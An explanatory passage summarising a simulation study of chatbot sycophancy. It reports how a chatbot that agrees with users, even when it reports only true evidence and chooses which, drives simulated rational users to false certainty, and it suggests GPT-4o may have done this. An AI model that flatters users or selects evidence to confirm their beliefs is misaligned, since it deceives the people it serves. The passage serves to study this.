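The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that was sycophantic in every round. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% of rounds caused significantly more false certainty than an impartial one.

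They then allowed the chatbot to report only true evidence. False certainty became less common, but it still increased with sycophancy because the chatbot could choose which true evidence to report. If the user voices the false belief, a chatbot that is always sycophantic reports evidence for it whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence supports it, which happens 1 − 0.6², or 64%, of the time. An impartial chatbot reports evidence for the false belief 40% of the time. If the user voices the true belief, the sycophantic chatbot reports evidence for the false one only when both pieces support it, which happens 0.4², or 16%, of the time.

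Each report multiplies or divides the user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4). While the user is undecided, most reports favour the truth, because only 40% (the average of 64% and 16%) favour the falsehood. Once the user is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, most reports favour it. An undecided user passes that point after receiving three more misleading reports than accurate ones, and becomes 99% sure after receiving 12 more misleading than accurate.

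A chatbot can suggest a conspiracy using only true statements. It could mention that the council met in private, that a test was late and that an engineer resigned, but leave out the ordinary explanations. GPT-4o may have done the same in Costello and colleagues' accuracy experiment.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how much. These users were much harder to mislead and usually saw through a chatbot that nearly always agreed with them, but moderate sycophancy still made them falsely certain more often. They were also more vulnerable to a sycophantic chatbot that selected true evidence than to one that invented evidence, probably because selective evidence is harder to recognise.

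The researchers treat the ideal user's performance as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. This limit holds only for people who get all their information from the chatbot. The simulated user can't ask a friend, read a newspaper or stop talking, and any of these could break the cycle. The simulation therefore shows that true statements can be enough to mislead a rational person, but it can't be used to estimate how many people they mislead.
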